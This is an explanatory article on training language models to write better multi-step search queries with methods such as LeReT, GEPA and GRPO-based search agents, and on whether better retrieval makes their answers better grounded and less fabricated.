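# Training language models to write better search queries at each step, and whether it makes their answers better grounded

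## How a multi-step search pipeline works and what it means for an answer to be grounded

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that dates from 2020, a search fetches documents and a language model answers a question with those documents in its input. Without them, the model relies on what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at a fixed date, leaves out private records and is thin on obscure subjects, and when the model lacks the information it needs, it often writes a fluent answer anyway. The fetched documents supply some of the missing information, and readers can check the answer against them.

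The simplest RAG system searches once, with the user's question as the query. Many newer systems search several times, and the model writes each query after reading the results of the last one. Developers train models to write these queries better, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The hope behind much of this work is that a model that finds more of the evidence will make less up. But a system can get better at searching while its answers get no better, or even get worse.

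### A question that one search cannot answer

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) discusses the question "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171–1174 monarch belong to?" Answering it takes three facts. A system working in order would first search for the king of Burma from 1171 to 1174 and find Naratheinkha. It would then search for Naratheinkha's father and find Narathu, and a third search would show that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. Each of these rounds of search is a hop.

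The second query contains the name "Naratheinkha", which isn't in the user's question, so the model can't write that query until the first results come back, unless it already knows the name. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that search in several steps, attributes the failure of single searches to the way later lookups depend on what earlier steps established.

The run that Huang and colleagues print is messier than the ideal one. Their system is a search agent, a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. It began by putting everything into one query, "Burma monarch 1171-1174 father king dynasty". The search returned passages titled Narathu, Naratheinkha and Saw Lu (an earlier king). The Naratheinkha passage identifies the monarch, and the Narathu passage gives the dynasty. But none of the three establishes that Narathu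 was Naratheinkha's father, so the agent had the first and last facts it needed but not the one connecting them.

The model could guess that Naratheinkha's father was Narathu, who reigned until 1171, since kings often succeed their fathers, but Naratheinkha himself was succeeded by his brother. Wikipedia's article on Naratheinkha names his father, but only below the opening paragraph. Huang and colleagues split their copy of Wikipedia into 100-word chunks, so a search can return the article's opening without the sentence that names the father. A second query, "Naratheinkha father", would probably find that sentence.

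Father and son belonged to the same dynasty, so a system that ignored the word "father" and reported the son's dynasty would also answer "Pagan" and score full marks.

A single search can sometimes answer a question designed to need several. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,680 questions about the records of a simulated retail business. The hardest questions chain three lookups. Of the correct answers to those, 83.8% took at least three steps and 7.9% took only one, where a step is one database query or one text search.

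### The parts of the pipeline

*Grounding by Trying* (Hsu, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines the pipeline formally. A user asks a question *u*, and a language model, the query writer, turns it into a first query *q*₁. A retriever compares *q*₁ with the documents in a fixed collection, the corpus, and returns a ranked list *D*₁. The query writer then reads *u* and *D*₁ and writes *q*₂. After *H* rounds of querying and retrieval, called hops, a second language model, the generator, receives the question and everything retrieved, *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₕ, and writes the answer.

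In that design the number of hops is fixed, and Hsu and colleagues train only the query writer. By contrast, a search agent, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, is a policy that chooses at each step whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop, based on a memory of everything so far. Often one model writes both the queries and the answer, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, which use a model with four billion parameters. If researchers train only a separate query writer, any change in the answers must come through the retrieved documents, whereas training a single model to search may also change how readily it answers.

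Retrievers come in several kinds:

- A keyword retriever scores documents by the words they share with the query, and usually gives rare words more weight. It does well with an unusual name like "Naratheinkha" and badly when the query has "monarch" and the document has "king".
- An embedding retriever turns the query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the query's. It can match "monarch" with "king", though one vector has to stand for a whole passage.
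- A ColBERT-style retriever, after the system of that name, keeps a vector for every word or word fragment. It pairs each part of the query with its closest match in the passage and adds up the similarities, which preserves more detail at the price of a larger index.

Any retriever returns only the *k* highest-ranked passages, the "top *k*". Huang and colleagues use an embedding retriever with *k* = 3 to search all of Wikipedia, split into more than 29 million chunks. Three searches therefore show their model at most nine chunks, or about 900 words. A larger *k* would catch more relevant passages but also more irrelevant text, and language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

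### Benchmarks and scores

Four sets of questions recur in this field, and all draw on Wikipedia.

- HotpotQA asks questions that need up to two articles. In most of them one article supplies the name that leads to the other.
- HoVer gives a claim to verify instead of a question to answer, and the evidence can span up to four articles.
- MuSiQue chains two to four simple questions into one, so that each answer feeds the next.
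- 2WikiMultiHopQA combines Wikipedia text with relations from the database Wikidata, and records the chain of facts behind each answer.

The datasets also count "hops", the facts that a question links together. An agent may need more or fewer searches than there are hops.

For each question, annotators have marked the gold documents, those that contain the evidence. Recall is the share of a question's gold documents that the searches retrieved. If a question has two and the system found one, recall is 50%. Recall takes no account of order, so researchers often add average precision, which rewards a retriever for placing gold documents near the top:

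AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k) × rel(k)

Here R is the number of gold documents, P(k) is the share of the first k results that are gold, and rel(k) is 1 if the result at rank k is gold and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all ranks. Suppose a question has two gold documents and the retriever puts them at ranks 1 and 4. The precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the average precision is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. If the same two documents were at ranks 3 and 4, the average precision would drop to (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or about 0.42, even though recall is 100% in both cases.

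Neither number gives the share of questions for which the system found enough evidence to answer. The single search in the Burma run covered two of the three links, or 67%, and still left the question open. An average recall of 50% over many two-document questions could mean that the system found one document for every question and can answer none of them from what it found, or that it found both documents for half the questions and neither for the rest. Gold annotations can also be too strict. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about the historian Robert Rosenstone's university, where the introductory passage already names Caltech but the annotation also requires a second passage about his career. A system that stops after the first passage can answer the question, even though it has found only half the annotated evidence.

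Scores for the answer are even cruder. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, usually after a program removes capitalization, punctuation and articles. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of two shares, how much of the answer appears in the reference and how much of the reference appears in the answer. If the reference is "Pagan dynasty", the answer "Pagan" gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. "He belonged to the Pagan dynasty" is correct but gets an F1 of only 0.57, while "Toungoo dynasty" is wrong but gets 0.50 because it shares the word "dynasty". These distortions partly average out over thousands of short answers, but small differences in F1 are still somewhat suspect. Many recent studies use a language model to judge answers instead. Choi and colleagues' judge agreed almost perfectly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where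 1 is complete agreement), partly because the questions had well-defined answers.

### Correct answers and supported answers

EM, F1 and most such judges compare the answer with a reference, not with the retrieved documents. An answer is grounded, or supported, if its claims follow from the retrieved documents, whether or not those documents are true. An answer can therefore be correct but unsupported, or supported but incorrect. The table shows an example of each for the Burma question, with retrieved documents and answers invented for illustration.

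| Outcome | What the searches returned | Answer | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | Passages for all three links | Pagan dynasty | 1 |
| Correct from memory, without support | Passages about Burmese temples | Pagan dynasty | 1 |
| Supported by a false document | All three links, but the page on Narathu wrongly puts him in the Toungoo dynasty | Toungoo dynasty | 0 |
| Fabricated | A passage on Naratheinkha that names neither his father nor a dynasty | Konbaung dynasty | 0 |
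| Abstention | The same passage on Naratheinkha | The passages do not name the father | 0 |

A fabricated answer is a confident answer that is wrong and that the retrieved documents do not support. Abstaining means saying that the evidence found is not enough. Exact match (EM) scores both fabrications and abstentions as 0, and it scores a correct answer as 1 whether the model found it in the retrieved documents or happened to recall it from memory. A training signal that depends only on the final answer also misses both distinctions.

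How often correctness and support differ depends on the material. Choi and colleagues had ten language models answer all their retail questions. A separate judge model, which did not see the reference answers, checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim. Of the 16,800 answers, 42.0% were correct and supported, and only 0.9% were correct without support, as expected for a simulated business whose sales figures no model can have memorised. Another 32.4% were incorrect and unsupported. The fabrication rate is at most this high, since these answers may include abstentions, which were not counted separately.

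The remaining 24.7% were incorrect but supported. The system probably often fetched accurate records that answered a slightly different question. False documents are an unlikely cause, because the reference answers come from the same database that the system searches. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes how a search agent given true evidence about a similar question may use that question's answer for the one the user asked. A prompt telling the agent to check the question's constraints made this rarer but did not eliminate it. In the Burma case, a true passage about the dynasty of another king's father would cause this error. A case similar to the third row of the table can therefore arise even when every document is true, and a judge that checks only whether the documents contain the claim can miss it.

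Memory plays a larger part in answering questions about Wikipedia. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024 on the benchmark questions without search. Its EM was 20.3% on HotpotQA, 25.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.1% on MuSiQue. Some of the correct answers will be guesses on yes-or-no questions, and larger models presumably remember more. A gain in EM on HotpotQA is therefore weaker evidence that a model is using documents than the same gain on MuSiQue would be.

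Even when the retrieved documents support an answer, the model may not have used them. It may have found a passage containing the answer but written what it already knew. To test this, Cheng and colleagues replaced the fact that gave the answer in the retrieved text and checked whether the model's answer changed. They used the same model, prompted to search but not trained for it, on Natural Questions, a set of real search engine queries. Among the cases where the model had searched and been right, it kept its original answer in 6.1%, so it mostly relied on the retrieved text, at least on these fairly simple questions.

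Even among correct answers with citations, the quality of the evidence varies. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) compares four search runs that all give the right answer, 1945. In the first, the agent cites two independent sources. In the second, it gives three citations that all trace back to one source. In the third, it retrieves conflicting evidence and ignores it, and in the fourth, it cites conflicting evidence as if it agreed. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for all four. The second pattern, at least, is common in practice. Among 256 runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant whose answers had passed a correctness check, 33.2% cited several web addresses that traced back to the same origin.

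### What better searching can do to the fabrication rate

To relate finding evidence to making things up, we need to define when the evidence is enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved documents as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible, definite answer to the question from them, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The reader may combine facts across documents but may not invent a connection that the documents leave out, so the passages about the two kings are insufficient without the father link. Applying the definition doesn't require a reference answer, so it can be used on live questions. A language model applying it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

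Every question then falls on one side or the other, and the overall rate is a weighted average:

fabrication rate = (share of questions with sufficient documents × fabrication rate when they suffice) + (share with insufficient documents × fabrication rate when they do not)

This is true by definition. Both terms matter in practice, because Joren and colleagues found that the models of 2024 gave wrong answers on both sides of the line. (Their "hallucination" label covers any wrong answer that is not an abstention, so it is somewhat broader than fabrication.)

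Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the documents are sufficient for 55% of questions, and the model fabricates 10% of the time when they are sufficient and 50% of the time when they are not. The overall fabrication rate is 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 50% = 28%. If better queries raise sufficiency to 80% and nothing else changes, the rate falls by more than a third, to 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 50% = 18%. But suppose the training that improved the queries also taught the model to answer regardless of what it finds, so that it fabricates 90% of the time when the documents are insufficient. The rate is then 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 90% = 26%, only slightly below the original 28%. If it fabricated every time the documents were insufficient, the rate would return to 28%.

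The fabrication rate with sufficient documents is easier to overlook, but it affects the total more once searching is good. With sufficiency at 80%, each percentage point on this rate changes the total by 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for the rate without sufficient documents. An increase in this rate from 10% to 22.5% would bring the total back to 28%.

The case for better queries depends on the two rates staying roughly constant, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Rewarding correct answers gives a model no credit for abstaining and sometimes rewards a guess. Retrieved documents may also make a model less likely to abstain. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, although GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. And when better queries find sufficient documents for the easier questions, the questions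 still lacking them are the harder ones, so the fabrication rate among those can rise even if the model behaves exactly as before on each question. If that rate rose after training, an experimenter would have to compare the same questions before and after to know whether the model had changed.

The identity also leaves out answers that rest on false documents. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a page that wrongly puts Narathu in the Toungoo dynasty can still be sufficient, because it yields a plausible answer. A model that repeats the error gives a wrong answer that the page supports, so the answer doesn't count toward the fabrication rate. A system that learns to write better queries could therefore fabricate less but mislead its users just as often, if those queries lead it to less accurate pages.

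## Training on retrieved documents: the LeReT experiment

HotpotQA and HoVer come with gold documents, but not with the queries that would find them, so training a model to write queries requires another way to tell good queries from bad ones. The most direct way is to run each query and check whether it retrieves the gold documents. Hsu and colleagues based their training method, LeReT (Learning to Retrieve by Trying), on this idea. Their models found much more of the evidence after training, though part of that gain could have been achieved with fewer resources.

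### Query writing before LeReT

*Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) introduced GoldEn Retriever, which searched Wikipedia twice for each HotpotQA question. One example question asks which novel by the author of *Armada* will be adapted into a film by Steven Spielberg. The question doesn't name the author, Ernest Cline, so the system has to find the article on *Armada* before it can search for Cline.

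GoldEn's query writer was a small neural network that could only copy a stretch of text from the question or the paragraphs already retrieved and use it as the query. Qi and colleagues used the gold documents to create its training examples. A program looked for the longest overlaps between the text already available and the next gold document, ran each overlap as a query, and kept the one that retrieved the document best. In the *Armada* example, the overlap is first the novel's title and then the name "Ernest Cline".

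Researchers had already used reinforcement learning to train systems that rewrote the query for a single search. Qi and colleagues decided against it for repeated searches. They considered it inefficient and too noisy from the second query on, because what the model reads then depends on all its earlier searches.

With ten paragraphs per question, GoldEn found both gold documents for 61.0% of questions, compared with 36.9% for a single search that used the question itself as the query. But GoldEn could only copy an unbroken string from the text as its query, which ruled out some searches a person would try. For a question about a song that a group of three named musicians released on 15 January 1999, Qi and colleagues note that a person would probably search for "Eiffel 65 song released 15 January 1999", which appears nowhere in the text. A later system, IRRR, could skip words when it copied,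 according to *Cheater's Bowl* (2022), but it still couldn't use a word that wasn't in the text.

For a while, researchers mostly relied on prompts to get large language models to write search queries. In Self-Ask, by Ofir Press and colleagues, the model writes a follow-up question, which can go to a search engine, before it answers the main one. In IRCoT, by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues, the model writes a sentence of reasoning, which serves as the next query, and the results feed into the next sentence. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the instructions and examples in the prompt limit how good the queries can be.

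DSPy, a programming framework for language model pipelines, automatically selects worked examples for the prompt (few-shot examples). It runs the pipeline on training questions, keeps the runs that ended in a correct answer, and tests which of them work best as examples. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the successful runs. In both cases, the model learns only by imitating successful runs. LeReT also uses the failed queries, by comparing good and bad queries for the same question.

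### How LeReT collects its training data

LeReT first uses DSPy to produce several few-shot prompts independently, four for HotpotQA and three for HoVer. For each training question, the query writer produces one query under each prompt, and the queries tend to differ because the prompts contain different worked examples. The retriever runs every query, and each query's reward is the average precision of the documents found so far.

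The table shows two search hops for the *Armada* question. The queries and ranks are invented, and each search returns three documents. The gold documents are the articles on *Armada* and on Ernest Cline.

| Hop | Query | Gold documents found so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Armada novel author | *Armada* at rank 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | author of Armada | *Armada* at rank 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Armada | None (articles on the Spanish fleet) | 0 |
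| 1 | Spielberg film adaptation of novel | None | 0 |
| 2 | Ernest Cline | *Armada* at rank 1, Cline at rank 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Ernest Cline Spielberg film | *Armada* at rank 1, Cline at rank 6 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Armada film adaptation | *Armada* at rank 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | novels adapted by Spielberg | *Armada* at rank 1 | 0.50 |

Four queries form six pairs, and LeReT keeps every pair whose rewards differ. In the first hop this leaves five pairs, because the two queries that found nothing have the same reward. "Armada novel author" is preferred to the other three queries, and "author of Armada" is preferred to the two that found nothing.

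Continuing from all four result lists would multiply the work at every hop, so LeReT picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the rewards. Here it would pick the list with *Armada* at rank 1 two-thirds of the time. It drops any list with the maximum reward of 1, because there is nothing left to find. Sampling by reward also means that a list without gold documents is never chosen over a list that has some, so the model gets little training in recovering from a search that failed completely.

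Suppose LeReT picks the list with *Armada* at rank 1. The model then reads the question and the three documents, one of which names Cline, and writes four new queries. LeReT computes the reward over the documents from both searches in order, so the top article from the second search is at rank 4. Five pairs again have different rewards.

This procedure produced 494,208 pairs from the full HotpotQA training set of 90,447 questions, or about 5.5 per question out of a possible 12. Most of the improvement came early in that training run, so Hsu and colleagues used only a quarter of the questions in their later experiments.

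### How the model learns from the pairs

The queries came from a model with worked examples in its prompt, but the finished model must write queries without them. The first of LeReT's two training stages is therefore context distillation. It fine-tunes the model on the queries from the best prompt, with the worked examples removed from the input, so that the model learns to write as if they were still there.

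The second stage uses identity policy optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, developed for training on people's choices between two texts. In LeReT, average precision replaces the human judge. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is

L = E[ ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) − 1/(2τ) )² ], where r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

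Here x is the question plus the documents found so far, y₊ is the better query of a pair and y₋ is the worse one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives query y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability given by a frozen reference copy of the model, saved when this stage began. So r is positive if training has made a query more likely and negative if less likely. E is the average over all pairs. The constant τ sets how far apart the values of r for y₊ and y₋ should end up.

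Hsu and colleagues set τ to 0.05, which makes the target gap 1/(2 × 0.05) = 10. At the start of training, both values of r are 0, so the loss for any pair is 10² = 100. If training doubles the probability of "Armada novel author" and halves that of "Armada", the gap becomes log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39, and the loss falls to (1.39 − 10)², or about 74. The loss reaches zero when the ratio of the better query's probability to the worse one's has grown by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and rises again if the ratio grows further.

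Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a better-known method, has no such stopping point. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when one option always beats another, DPO's ideal solution gives the other a probability of zero, however strongly the developer tries to keep the model close to the reference. This applies to every preference in LeReT, because the formula always ranks the same two result lists the same way.

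With IPO the developer can, at least in principle, control the outcome by choosing τ. If the reference model gives two options 50% each, training moves the preferred one to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1/(2τ))). That is 62% for τ = 1 and 99.995% for τ = 0.05, the value LeReT uses, so the loss barely restrains the model in LeReT. The low learning rate and training for only two passes over the data probably do more to keep the model near its starting point.

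The target gap is also the same for every pair. A pair of queries scoring 0.75 and 0.67 counts as much as a pair scoring 0.50 and 0, so the model learns which query was better but not by how much.

### How much more evidence the trained models found

Hsu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B with a ColBERT-style retriever. The table shows recall in per cent after the last hop (the second for HotpotQA and the fourth for HoVer). "Best shared prompt" is the best of the few-shot prompts used for sampling, with the same examples at every hop. "Prompt for each hop" means DSPy chose separate examples for each hop.

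| Dataset and model | No examples | Best shared prompt | Prompt for each hop | Distillation only | Full LeReT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama | 54.7 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma | 70.9 | 66.7 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 79.9 |
| HoVer, Llama | 50.0 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 66.9 | 76.9 |
| HoVer, Gemma | 50.1 | 59.3 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 79.4 |

LeReT added 9 to 29 points over the untrained models, and 9 to 17 over the best result that any of these prompts achieved without training. For Gemma on HoVer, prompting alone accounted for 18 of the 29 points, but on HotpotQA the worked examples made Gemma's searches worse. The IPO stage added 7 to 10 points in each row. The rest came from distillation, which trains the model to imitate queries written under a good prompt.

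Most of the advantage appeared in the later searches. On HoVer, the trained Llama was 8 points ahead after its first query (45.8% against 37.9%) and 27 points ahead after its fourth. The three additional searches added 31 points for the trained model and 12 for the untrained one. Hsu and colleagues suggest that poor early results distract the model when it writes later queries, so better early queries would also improve the later ones.

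Each HotpotQA question has two gold documents, so an average recall of 77.1% means the trained Llama found both for between 54% and 77% of questions.

The untrained Llama was also a weak starting point. Its average recall on HotpotQA was 54.7% after two searches, while a single keyword search with the unaltered question averaged 62.4%. Qi and colleagues' 2019 system averaged 75.5%, close to the trained Llama. The comparison is rough, since Qi and colleagues had tuned their keyword search to favour matching titles and the systems may have returned different numbers of documents. But it suggests that some of LeReT's gain came from fixing bad queries that a simpler system would never have sent.

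The training carried over from one dataset to the other, though unevenly. Llama trained on HotpotQA reached 71.2% on HoVer, not far below the 76.9% it reached when trained on HoVer. Gemma trained on HoVer reached 73.8% on HotpotQA, only 3 points better than with no training. This gain looks larger in Hsu and colleagues' comparison because the baseline listed there for Gemma matches Llama's figures. Both datasets draw on Wikipedia, so this is a fairly mild test. On open-ended questions that a GPT model had written from Wikipedia articles, training improved retrieval by only about 8.5%. The method also worked with a different search engine, and the additional documents led to more correct answers.

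### Which parts of the method mattered

The usual way to get varied output from a language model is to raise its temperature, which makes its choices more random. Hsu and colleagues argue that varying the prompts works better, and they trained Llama on four sets of HotpotQA queries to compare the two methods.

| How the training queries were sampled | Recall after two hops (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples, temperature 2.0 | 69.9 |
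| One fixed prompt, temperature 2.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied prompts, temperature 2.0 | 73.7 |
| Varied prompts, temperature 0.7 | 78.1 |

The likely reason is the quality of the queries, since a model can't learn to prefer a good query if none of its attempts was good. With varied prompts at temperature 0.7, at least one query earned the maximum reward for 54.2% of questions, compared with 41.0% at temperature 2.0 without examples.

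The table supports the case for varied prompts less clearly than Hsu and colleagues suggest. Replacing one prompt with several added 2.9 points, while lowering the temperature added 4.5. Hsu and colleagues did not train on queries from a single prompt at a temperature of 0.7, so it remains unclear how much varying the prompts matters at a normal temperature.

Training on every hop gave higher recall than training on only the early hops, but the early hops alone still produced most of the total gain. When the HotpotQA data covered only the first search, recall after two hops was 70.8%, compared with 77.1% when it covered both. On HoVer, data from the first two of four hops gave 73.6%, compared with 76.9% for all four. Much of what the models learned must therefore apply to any query.

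A second round of training raised recall a little further. Hsu and colleagues trained each model on half the questions, had it write queries for the other half, and then trained it again. Gemma's recall on HotpotQA rose from 78.2% after one round to 82.3% after two, compared with 79.9% when it trained on all the data at once. Llama's recall on HoVer rose from 73.5% to 78.2%, compared with 76.9% when it trained on all the data at once. The second half of the data is better because the improved model writes better queries.

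The choice of reward also mattered: in a smaller test, a reward based on the final answer produced less recall than average precision did.

### The shortcut of scoring each search alone

LeReT scores each query only on the documents found up to that point, although in principle the score should also reflect how the query helps later searches. The assumption is that the results with the higher score now are also the better starting point for the next search.

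To check the assumption, Hsu and colleagues ran two hops on all 90,447 HotpotQA training questions. They took two first-hop lists with different rewards and continued the search from both. The list with the lower reward after the first hop led to the higher reward after the second in only 0.026% of cases, or about 24 questions assuming one comparison per question.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring makes it hard for a later search to make up for a poor first one. The final reward counts the documents from the first search again, and average precision gives more weight to gold documents near the top. Suppose one first search for the *Armada* question returns three documents with the *Armada* article at rank 1, and another returns three documents, none of them gold. The list with *Armada* will score at least 0.50, even if the next search finds nothing. If the next search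 from the other list returns both gold documents as its top two results, they are at ranks 4 and 5, and the reward is (1/4 + 2/5)/2, or about 0.33. That is lower than 0.50, even though this list now has both gold documents and the other has only one. Comparing final recall would have been a fairer test.

The shortcut can fail when the most useful first query doesn't retrieve a gold document. A search for the father of a Burmese king might begin with a list of Pagan rulers. If annotators hadn't marked that list as evidence, the query would earn no reward, even though it makes the next one easy. Two lists of results with equal scores can also differ in value if only one contains the name that the next query needs, and LeReT learns nothing from that difference. Such cases are probably rare in HotpotQA, where most questions can be answered from two short articles, and more common in longer chains.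 Hsu and colleagues' check did not cover HoVer's four hops.

### Where the results may not apply

LeReT's reward requires gold documents for every training question. A company that wants to search its own records usually has none and would have to pay annotators to mark them. If annotators missed an equally good article, a query that finds it counts as a failure.

The corpus was also unusually convenient because it contained only the abstracts of Wikipedia articles from 2017, so each document was short and had a clear subject. It would not include the sentence that names Naratheinkha's father. The number of searches was fixed, so the models also never had to decide whether they had found enough.

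Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both date from 2024. Current models presumably write better queries without special training, so they would have less to gain from it. The HotpotQA results also suggest this, since Gemma started 16 points above Llama and improved by less than half as much.

### Whether better prompts can do the same

The DSPy prompts in Hsu and colleagues' comparison mainly supplied worked examples. Later prompt optimisers rewrite the instructions, and *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can beat reinforcement learning.

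GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round it picks one, runs the pipeline on three training questions, and shows a language model the full record of the run and written feedback. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the feedback lists the gold documents the searches missed. The language model then rewrites the prompt for one step of the pipeline. If the score on the three questions improves, GEPA adds the new version to the pool and tests it on a separate validation set. GEPA chooses the next candidate from the prompts with the top score on at least one validation question, so a prompt that is mediocre on average but solves an unusual case can still be chosen.

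For the second search on HotpotQA, the original prompt only instructed the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version is a page long. It instructs the model to look for what the first search missed, often a broader or related subject, and not to rephrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

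Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several runs for each question and trains the model to favour those that score above the group's average. They scored HotpotQA on the final answer and HoVer on retrieval of the gold documents.

| Method | HotpotQA | HoVer | Runs of the pipeline |
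|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.3 | 35.3 | none |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.7 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 52.3 | about 7,000 |

The HoVer column is more relevant to query writing. On HotpotQA, GEPA also rewrote the answering prompt, so part of the 20-point gain there may come from answers that match the expected wording more closely.

GEPA clearly beat this use of reinforcement learning, but the comparison is weak evidence about LeReT, which Agrawal and colleagues did not test. GRPO used only 150 training questions, while LeReT used more than 10,000. GRPO also learned only from a score, whereas GEPA received feedback on which documents were missing. GRPO's gain of a single point on HotpotQA suggests that the model learned little from the training. GEPA's lead was similar when Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to update all the model's weights, instead of a small added set, on a two-hop version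 of HoVer.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reproduced GEPA's gains on Qwen3 8B, with scores rising from 40.3 to 63.3 on HotpotQA and from 33.7 to 53.3 on HoVer. Chen also tried a much simpler method, in which a language model proposes prompts after seeing a few random training examples, and the prompt with the best validation score is kept. With GPT-4.1 mini, this method matched GEPA's average over six benchmarks, although GEPA stayed 6 points ahead on HotpotQA. Much of the benefit therefore comes from trying many prompts and keeping the best, which is also how DSPy chose the prompts that LeReT started from.

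Newer models may gain less. *FAPO* (2026) reports that with GPT-5.4 mini, GEPA raised the HotpotQA score only from 55.6 to 56.2, well within the noise, and the HoVer score from 26.3 to 31.8. A different prompt optimiser reached 69.6 on HotpotQA with the same model, so better instructions existed than those GEPA found. On HoVer, rewording was not enough, and the score rose to 80.3 only after that optimiser extended the pipeline from three hops to four or five and had it send several queries at a time.

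## Training on the final answer alone, and what it does to the queries

LeReT can train only on questions that come with gold documents. In 2025, many developers adopted a method that needs only questions and reference answers. They let a search agent attempt a question from start to finish, score only its final answer, and use reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. Training with this outcome reward raises answer scores considerably, but when researchers tested the queries directly in 2026, most of the trained models found no more evidence per query than the untrained model did, and some found less.

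### Search-R1 and ReSearch

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters. The prompt instructs the model to reason, to write a query between two markers whenever it lacks knowledge, and to put its answer between another pair. After each query, a program pauses generation, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text. The model then continues until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The reward is the answer's exact match (EM) score, with no separate reward for the queries.

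The text of an attempt mixes the model's own words with passages from Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the words in an attempt, so it would otherwise also train the model on passages it didn't write. Jin and colleagues mask the passages, leaving them out of the loss while still letting the model read them. The 7B model averaged 43.1% exact match (EM) over seven benchmarks with masking and 34.3% without it.

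An untrained model of the same size that searched once, using the question as its query, averaged 30.4%. Some of the 12.7-point difference probably has nothing to do with searching, because similar training without search raised a 7B model from 18.1% to 27.1%. Such training may help a model use what it remembers, or just teach it to give the short answers that EM rewards.

*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the answer's F1 score as the reward, with 0.1 for a completely wrong answer in the right format. The 7B model was trained only on MuSiQue, but it beat the best prompting method by 9 to 20 points in exact match on four benchmarks, including three it had not been trained on. On MuSiQue, exact match rose from 8.7% to 22.3%.

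### Learning from a group of attempts

ReSearch and most later systems use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt's reward *r* becomes an advantage *A*:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The table shows five invented attempts at the question about the Burmese king's father. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

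| What the searches found | Answer | EM | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages for all three links | Pagan dynasty | 1 | +1.22 |
| Passages about Burmese temples | Pagan dynasty (a guess) | 1 | +1.22 |
| Passages for all three links | He belonged to the Pagan dynasty | 0 | −0.82 |
| Both kings, but not the link between them | Toungoo dynasty | 0 | −0.82 |
| Passages about Burmese temples | Konbaung dynasty | 0 | −0.82 |

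GRPO makes every word in a successful attempt more likely, including the queries, and every word in a failed attempt less likely. A clip limits each update, typically once a word's probability has changed by about 20% since the attempt. In this group, the useless query before the lucky guess is reinforced as much as the queries that found everything. The good queries in the third attempt become less likely because the model answered in a full sentence. Over thousands of questions, such accidents should mostly cancel out, since better queries lead to correct answers more often. They cancel out less well if the model can often answer without the evidence.

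If all five attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt found two of the three facts and the others found none. The same happens if all five succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *K* attempts has equal scores with probability

p^K + (1 − p)^K

as Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, point out. For five attempts this is 6% when *p* is 50%, but 59% when *p* is 10% or 90%, so most of the learning comes from questions of middling difficulty.

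A question gives no training signal when all the model's attempts at it get the same score, but it may give one later in training. Coelho and colleagues put such questions back into the pool, and about 20% of all their questions went from giving no signal to giving one. Reusing questions this way raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 64.9% with ordinary GRPO to 66.0%.

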